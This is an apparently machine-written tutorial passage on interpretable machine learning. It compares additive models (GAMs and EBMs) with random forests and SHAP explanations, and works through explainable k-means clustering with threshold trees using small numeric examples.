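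Han (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, found this kind of accuracy gap when predicting how far broadband subscriptions in 83,359 US census tracts fall below the national median. A random forest had an R² of 0.515 and a regularised linear regression 0.380. Rudin would not accept this as a fair test, because a linear model can only fit straight lines. Han didn't try an additive model with curves, so we don't know how much of the gap one would have closed.

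Han also replies to Rudin directly, contrasting the study's use of SHAP to screen areas for further investigation with high-stakes decisions about individuals. The distinction is sound, because a misleading explanation for one tract may lead officials to waste time on the wrong question, which is less serious than refusing someone a loan. But Han goes too far in saying that Shapley's guarantees make the explanations faithful enough, since the axioms only determine how to divide the prediction among the features.

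The study includes the kind of comparison that Rudin's weaker rule would require. The tenth of tracts that the model ranked highest contained 38.0 percent of the national shortfall in subscriptions. Picking the tracts with the lowest median income instead captured 35.2 percent. Ranking tracts by median income alone therefore gave most of the benefit of the screening.

### Additive models for regression

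A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts with a constant plus one curve for each feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d).

Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A straight line cannot fit some real relationships. For example, the risk that a person reoffends falls with age and then levels off.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM whose curves are step functions. It divides each feature's range into bins and gives each bin a constant contribution. Training cycles through the features over many rounds. At each step, the algorithm fits a very small tree on one feature to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for floor area add up to a single step function that can be plotted. An EBM can also include terms for selected pairs of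 features, which *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes as heatmaps next to the curves.

For a model without such pairs, SHAP has nothing to add to the charts. Under the marginal rule, each known feature contributes the height of its curve, and each missing feature contributes the average height of its curve over the background rows:

v(S) = c + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features + Σ (average of gⱼ) over the missing ones.

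When feature i joins a coalition, only its own term changes, from the average of gᵢ to gᵢ(xᵢ). The change is the same for every coalition, so averaging over coalitions leaves it as it is:

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of gᵢ over the background).

A feature's marginal SHAP value is therefore the model's curve for that feature, shifted to average zero over the background data. This holds even when the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

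An invented additive model with a constant of 245 thousand could produce the SHAP values of the house in the earlier examples:

| Thousands | Height of the curve for this house | Background average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | +60 | +15 | +45 |
| Location | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Age | −25 | −10 | −15 |

The base value is 245 + 15 + 0 − 10 = 250, and the prediction is 245 + 60 + 30 − 25 = 310. If the software has centred the curves on the training data, their heights are the SHAP values with that data as background.

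An owner can work out what 20 extra square metres would do to the predicted price by reading the floor-area curve at two points and subtracting. The difference is exact and the same for every house of that size, and the SHAP values of one house can't provide it. The two forests that shared a SHAP value of +10 used only floor area, so they were additive models too, and their curves would have shown how they differed.

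SHAP values are harder to interpret when an EBM contains terms for pairs of features. If it has a term for floor area and location together, SHAP divides that term's effect between the two features. The EBM's own charts show the effect separately, so they are more informative than the SHAP values in this case.

A GAM's curves can mislead even though they are easy to read. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training algorithms can produce equally accurate GAMs with contradictory curves. They also found that GAMs using only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data and treated rare groups unfairly, while tree-based GAMs, which include EBMs, offered the best balance. The Rashomon effect makes it likely that a simple model exists, but also that several exist and give contradictory explanations. An analyst should therefore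 refit an additive model on resampled rows, as with a forest, and distrust any curve that changes shape.

Additive models don't solve the causal problem either. In the subscription example, an additive model would probably also have learned to associate discounts with fewer renewals. The analyst would at least see the downward curve and could question it before anyone used the model.

### Accuracy compared with forests

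Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, tested nine models on 55 regression datasets, with at most 50,000 rows from each. They tuned eight of the models and used the ninth, a pre-trained neural network called TabPFN, without tuning. They turned off the EBM's pairwise interaction terms, which made it purely additive. Among the eight tuned models, the EBM had an average rank of 4.24 and the random forest 4.40, where 1 is best. This difference is not significant, because two models' average ranks had to differ by more than 1.416.

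The average adjusted R² gives a more detailed picture:

| Field | Datasets | Linear (ridge) | Additive EBM | Random forest | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and simulation | 13 | 0.674 | 0.796 | 0.870 | 0.943 |
| Behavioural and social | 10 | 0.398 | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.620 |
| Physics, chemistry and life sciences | 16 | 0.545 | 0.626 | 0.636 | 0.723 |
| Economics and pricing | 16 | 0.636 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.852 |

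On economic data, which include house sales, the additive model did as well as the forest. Both did much better than the linear model, which supports Rudin's point that linear models are too simple to represent interpretable models in general. On engineering data, the additive model left about 20 percent of the variance unexplained and the forest 13 percent. The additive model probably did worse because physical formulas often multiply quantities, which a sum of curves can't reproduce. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Gerber and Lloyd acknowledge that the EBM might have done better with its pairwise terms switched on.

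TabPFN was the most accurate model on most of the datasets, ahead of the random forest, although it needs a graphics processor and predicts slowly. An analyst who accepts an opaque model for the sake of accuracy should therefore try other models as well as a forest.

Additive models also overfit less. Gerber and Lloyd compared EBMs with tree ensembles (random forests or boosted trees) that had nearly the same test accuracy. In 37 of 43 comparisons, the EBM's accuracy dropped less from training data to test data. Across the benchmark, smaller drops tended to go with predictions that changed less after retraining.

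Billa and colleagues compared nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, while single trees and linear models were well behind. The study included no forests, so it doesn't show how the interpretable methods compare with them, but it suggests which interpretable models to try first. Billa and colleagues also cite a GAM-focused comparison by Kruschel and others as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

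### Clusters defined by a short tree

For clustering, the readable alternative is to let a small decision tree define the groups. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, use a threshold tree with one leaf per cluster. Each node compares one feature with one cut-off, so assigning a row to a cluster takes at most k − 1 tests, however many columns the table has. Unlike a surrogate classifier, a threshold tree replaces the k-means rule, so its explanations are exact, but its clusters are usually less compact.

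Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), works in three steps:

1. Run ordinary k-means and save the centroids and labels.
2. At a node that contains two or more centroids, consider every cut that leaves at least one centroid on each side. Count the cut's mistakes, which are the rows it separates from their own centroid.
3. Make the cut with the fewest mistakes, set the mistaken rows aside and repeat on both sides until every leaf contains one centroid.

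Suppose k-means has found three clusters in a table with two features:

| Cluster | Rows (x1, x2) | Centroid | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 8 |
| B | (2, 6), (2, 8), (6, 6), (6, 8), (8, 2) | (4.8, 6) | 52.8 |
| C | (20, 3), (20, 5) | (20, 4) | 2 |

The cut x1 ≤ 14 separates C from the rest without a mistake, so IMM makes it first. IMM then has to separate A from B. Every cut on x1 between their centroids makes two mistakes, but the cut x2 ≤ 4 makes only one, by putting the row (8, 2) on A's side. The finished tree assigns a row to C if x1 is above 14, otherwise to A if x2 is at most 4, and otherwise to B.

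The row (8, 2) now belongs to A. With the centroids recomputed, the squared errors are 48 for A, 20 for B and 2 for C. The total rises from 62.8 to 70, so the readable clusters have 11 percent more squared error.

*ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) reduces the total squared distance by adding leaves, several of which may belong to the same cluster. To choose the next cut quickly, it keeps the original centroids fixed. It assigns each new leaf to the centroid with the smallest total squared distance from the leaf's rows, and makes the cut that lowers the overall total most. In the example, the squared distance from (8, 2) is 50 to A's centroid and 26.24 to B's. Cutting A's leaf at x1 ≤ 5 and assigning the right-hand part to B lowers the total by 23.76, and no other cut lowers it. With four leaves, the tree reproduces the k-means clusters exactly, but the description of B is longer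 because it now includes rows with x2 up to 4 if x1 is between 5 and 14.

In theory, the increase in squared error can be much larger. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the best single cut has at most four times the squared error of the best unrestricted clustering. They also construct data with d features on which every cut has at least 3(1 − 1/d)² times the squared error of the best clustering, or 2.8 times with 30 features. For more clusters, an IMM tree has at most 8Hk + 2 times the squared error of the original clustering, where H is the depth of the tree. In the worst case, this bound grows with the square of k. On some data, the ratio of a tree's squared error to that of the best clustering grows at least in proportion to log k for every tree with k leaves.

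Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, prove an upper bound for k-means that grows with k × d × log k, which is tighter when there are few features (d). In tests on ten real datasets, their greedy algorithm produced trees with lower k-means error than IMM's. Theorists have since tightened these bounds.

Worst-case guarantees are a poor guide to results on ordinary data. In the example, the IMM guarantee allows the k-means objective to reach 50 times its original value, but it rose to only 1.11 times. Frost and colleagues found that IMM trees had objectives 5 to 30 percent higher than ordinary k-means. On eleven datasets, using between 2k and 4k leaves reduced the difference to 1 or 2 percent. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, probably because single pixels are poor features for describing a cluster.

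Training a standard decision tree on the cluster labels and stopping at k leaves is riskier. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a table with 500 rows near (−2, 0), 500 near (2, 0), and a third cluster of two rows very far away, at (−2, v) and (2, v). A standard tree first separates the two large groups, because that sorts the most labels, but this cut also splits the distant pair. With only three leaves, at least one distant row must then share a leaf with a large group, and the error grows without limit as v increases. The best threshold tree, which IMM also finds, isolates the distant pair first.

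A threshold tree still depends on the number of clusters, the scaling and the k-means run that supplied the centroids. But the analyst can convert its cut-offs back to the original units, so a marketing team can check a rule such as "more than 14 orders a year" against what it knows about its customers.

### Choosing between the two routes

Before choosing, the analyst should fit an EBM and a forest on the same training rows and compare their errors on the same held-out rows, in units that matter to the people who will use the predictions. If the forest's house-price predictions are off by 40,000 on average and the EBM's by 40,500, there is little reason to keep the forest and explain it afterwards. For clusters, the analyst should measure the percentage by which the threshold tree increases the squared error.

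If the gap in accuracy is large, how much it matters depends on the stakes. A bank that refuses loans should need a strong reason to use a model it can't show to applicants, and a gain of one percentage point in accuracy is hardly a strong reason. In a hospital the same gain could save lives, so the argument for the opaque model is stronger. The hospital would still need evidence that the gain holds for its own patients and that doctors make better decisions with the model.

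The audience determines how simple the model has to be. A loan officer can apply a five-line scorecard while talking to a customer, and a data scientist can study twelve curves in an afternoon. Nobody can keep sixty curves in mind, so a model of that size has less practical advantage over a forest with SHAP values, even if every curve is exact.

Replacing the model does not always help. An auditor looking for errors in a forest that a company already uses must explain that forest, because a new EBM might not share its errors. The same applies to customer segments that a sales team has used for years. The exact formula for the distance margin explains the existing assignments, whereas a threshold tree would move some customers to another segment.

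An analyst who is free to choose the model can use the forest to improve the interpretable one. Rudin also considers black boxes useful for establishing how much accuracy is possible. If the forest is clearly more accurate than an additive model, its SHAP interaction values may show that most of the difference comes from one pair of features, such as floor area and location. The analyst can add an interaction term for that pair to the EBM and compare the errors again. If the errors are now similar, the analyst can publish the EBM.
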